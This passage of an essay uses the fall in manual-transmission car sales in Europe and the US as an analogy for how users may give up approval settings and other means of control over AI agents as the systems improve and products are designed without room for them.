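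| Country | Manual share of new cars in 2001 | Manual share in 2024 | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 95% | 28% | 67 |
| Germany | 83% | 18% | 65 |
| UK | 86% | 22% | 64 |
| Spain | 97% | 41% | 56 |
| Italy | 98% | 48% | 50 |
| All five | 91% | 29% | 62 |

Munoz also gives a US share of 28% for 2001, far above EPA's figures for those years, so his older numbers may be less reliable. The decline is still clear. Auto Express' *Death of the manual car* (2026) reports that the UK share fell again in 2025, to 17%.

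Electric cars explain part of the decline, because most have only one gear. But the manual share also fell among UK petrol and diesel cars, from 55% in 2019 to 34% in 2025, according to autotrade.ie's *No more manual cars by 2030, suggests data firm* (2026).

Automatics used to be an expensive luxury and burned more fuel, so the early figures included drivers who chose a manual to save money as well as those who wanted control. As automatics became cheaper and better, the drivers who had chosen a manual only to save money switched. EPA says automatics are now generally more efficient than manuals and can perform better. Customers who keep control of an AI product only because they doubt the system could likewise give up that control as the system improves.

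Buyers who could most easily afford to pay for control mostly gave it up too. Automatics rose from 31% of sales among Europe's premium brands in 2001 to 97% in 2024. Vans have changed least, and 63% of new ones in the UK were still manual in 2025. Firms buy many of these vans and probably care more about cost than about the pleasure of changing gear.

A committed minority of car buyers chooses a manual transmission. According to Kalmowitz (2026), in *Half Of All BMW M2s In The U.S. Are Manual*, half of American BMW M2 buyers choose the manual, although the automatic is faster. They give up performance to keep a decision for themselves, which is a control premium. Motor1 found that 22% of US buyers of the Acura Integra took a manual in 2025, up from 19.8% the year before. The minority is much smaller for more ordinary cars. Autoblog's *The Manual Transmission Take Rate for Models With an Available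 Stick Shift* gives 7.2% for versions of the Honda Civic that offered a manual in 2024.

Even a loyal minority can lose its product, because carmakers have to develop and certify a manual gearbox however few they sell. Ben Hermer of the data firm Vehicle Data Global told Auto Express that 5% to 10% of new UK cars could still be manual in 2030 on current trends, but that manufacturers might stop making them anyway. Eurekar's *Manual cars a dying breed* (2026) reports that the UK's top 30 manufacturers offered 197 models with a manual in 2016 and 67 in 2026. Buyers in one country may also depend on demand in others. Autoblog says that Volkswagen dropped the manual from two models because of European emissions rules and weak interest in other countries, not because Americans had stopped wanting it.

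The skill of driving a manual is fading too, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. In 2024, 21% of students at the AA Driving School took and passed their test in an automatic, up from 9.5% five years earlier. Drivers who have never learned to change gear are unlikely to pay for a manual gearbox.

Software niches should be easier to sustain, because a setting costs less than a gearbox. If a carmaker spends $100 million developing a manual gearbox and earns an extra $1,000 on each one, it has to sell 100,000 to break even. Suppose an approval setting costs $1 million a year to maintain and an agent has 10 million users. The setting would pay for itself if 1% of them valued it at $10 a year. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic.

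The control would cost more to offer if developers began to design products without room for it, as electric cars are designed without room for a gearbox. An agent that works alone can stop and ask its user, but a thousand agents that depend on one another's results would all have to wait for the answer. A vendor might have to build a separate, slower product for the few customers who still wanted to be asked.
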